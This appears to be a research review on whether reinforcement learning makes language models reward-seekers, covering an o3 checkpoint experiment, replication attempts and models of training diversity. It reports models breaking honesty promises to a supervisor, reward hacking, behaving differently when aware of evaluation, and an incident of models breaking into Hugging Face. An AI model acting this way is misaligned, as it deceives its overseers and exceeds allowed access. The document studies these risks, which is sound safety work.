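In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

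| Checkpoint | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished did not make it noticeably less honest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise, even though the leadership wanted the opposite according to the same documents. A penalty for dishonesty could have the same effect on such a model, but the improvement would last only as long as the model believed that the grader wanted honesty.

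To check whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, the researchers also tested harmless coding preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Some of these tests set two authorities other than the grader against each other. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the pull towards the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between other authorities changed little. Better absorption alone would have increased both. The size of the trend varied between evaluations.

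GPT-OSS-120B showed a related effect. Teaching it opposite beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version that had been trained in reward hacking.

### What this means for released models

The experiment is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one o3 training run. It doesn't show how strong reward-seeking is in the o3 that OpenAI released, or in any other released model, because the checkpoints it studied had no safety training. The experiment didn't test whether safety training would reduce reward-seeking or only teach the model that graders also reward safe behaviour.

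*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, but one failed replication can't show whether that is the reason.

Meinke, who worked on the o3 experiment, goes beyond its results and thinks that current models are generally reward-seeking. The argument rests partly on an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so Meinke infers that it came from a general pursuit of high scores. That is a plausible reading, but one incident is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The narrower claim that models' awareness of being evaluated can affect the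 results of alignment tests has firmer support, because OpenAI reports that this has already happened.

### When reward-seeking should win

Most theories of reward-seeking treat it as one of several strategies that compete during training. According to Puria's (2026) summary in *Puria's Shortform*, when a behaviour earns a high reward, training makes the model better at it and strengthens the motivation behind it at the expense of other motivations. Both effects carry over to other tasks, more strongly to similar ones.

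Variety in the training environments could matter, as a rough example shows. Suppose a model produces 10,000 rewarded answers, spread evenly over several environments. In 1% of them it reasons about what the grader wants, and in the rest it uses a habit that works only in that environment. Suppose also that each rewarded answer strengthens the strategy behind it by the same amount. Reasoning about the grader is then strengthened in every environment, while each habit is strengthened only in its own.

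| Number of environments | Rewarded answers behind each local habit | Rewarded answers behind reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 100 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 100 |

With more than 99 environments, reasoning about the grader gets more reinforcement than any single habit, even though it started out rare. If the model initially did it half as often, this threshold would roughly double. This calculation assumes that practice in one environment helps fully in all the others. If only a tenth of the benefit carried over, the threshold would be close to 1,000 environments.

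*Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in a more detailed toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to dominate, and the boundary is close to a straight line with both quantities on logarithmic scales. But diverse training can't create reward-seeking if there is none to begin with. In the small policy where Soubki and colleagues could calculate every quantity exactly, a trait that appeared in no output couldn't spread or decline.

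*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, states the idea more generally. It proposes a framework for measuring the training pressures that make each trait more or less common, and checks it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Because the amount of computing is fixed, adding environments leaves less practice in each one, as in the table.

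### Whether variety still helps

This prediction seems to conflict with the case for broader training sets, which is that variety stops a model from learning a narrow rule. In a classic example, a game-playing program was supposed to collect a coin but learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. Moving the coin around during training fixes this, because running right then earns less reward than going for the coin.

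Højmark and colleagues argue that varied training may fail against reward-seeking. Variety removes a wrong rule only if following the rule sometimes lowers the model's reward. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward never loses reward by following the grader, however varied the tasks are. Varied training would still penalise wrong predictions about graders, but that would make the model better at seeking reward.

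The two arguments are compatible, because doing what the developers intend also works across environments, so variety favours it over local habits just as it favours reward-seeking. Which strategy gains on the other depends on how accurate the graders are. Suppose both earn an average of 0.8 where the grader is accurate. If every grader were accurate, neither would gain on the other. But if 5% of environments have a flawed grader, and there reward-seeking earns 1.0 and doing the intended task earns 0.2, the overall averages are 0.81 and 0.77. Under the simple update rule behind the Price equation, with a step size of 1, that gap of 0.04 multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by about 55 over 100 steps.

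On this account, adding environments without checking their graders is risky, and fixing them matters more as training becomes more varied. Accurate graders would not remove existing reward-seeking, because it would get as much reward as the intended behaviour.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally, so a test for one might miss the others. The essay considers it far from certain that any of them will arise, partly because inoculation prompting can help well-intentioned models compete. If the prompt permits a shortcut, a model that follows its instructions can take it too. In the example above, that model would also earn 1.0 in the flawed environments, and reward-seeking would lose its advantage. But inoculation prompting is one of the methods that left Dubiński and colleagues' models misaligned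 when the right cue appeared, so a developer who used it against reward-seeking would still need to test for misconduct that appears only in certain contexts.
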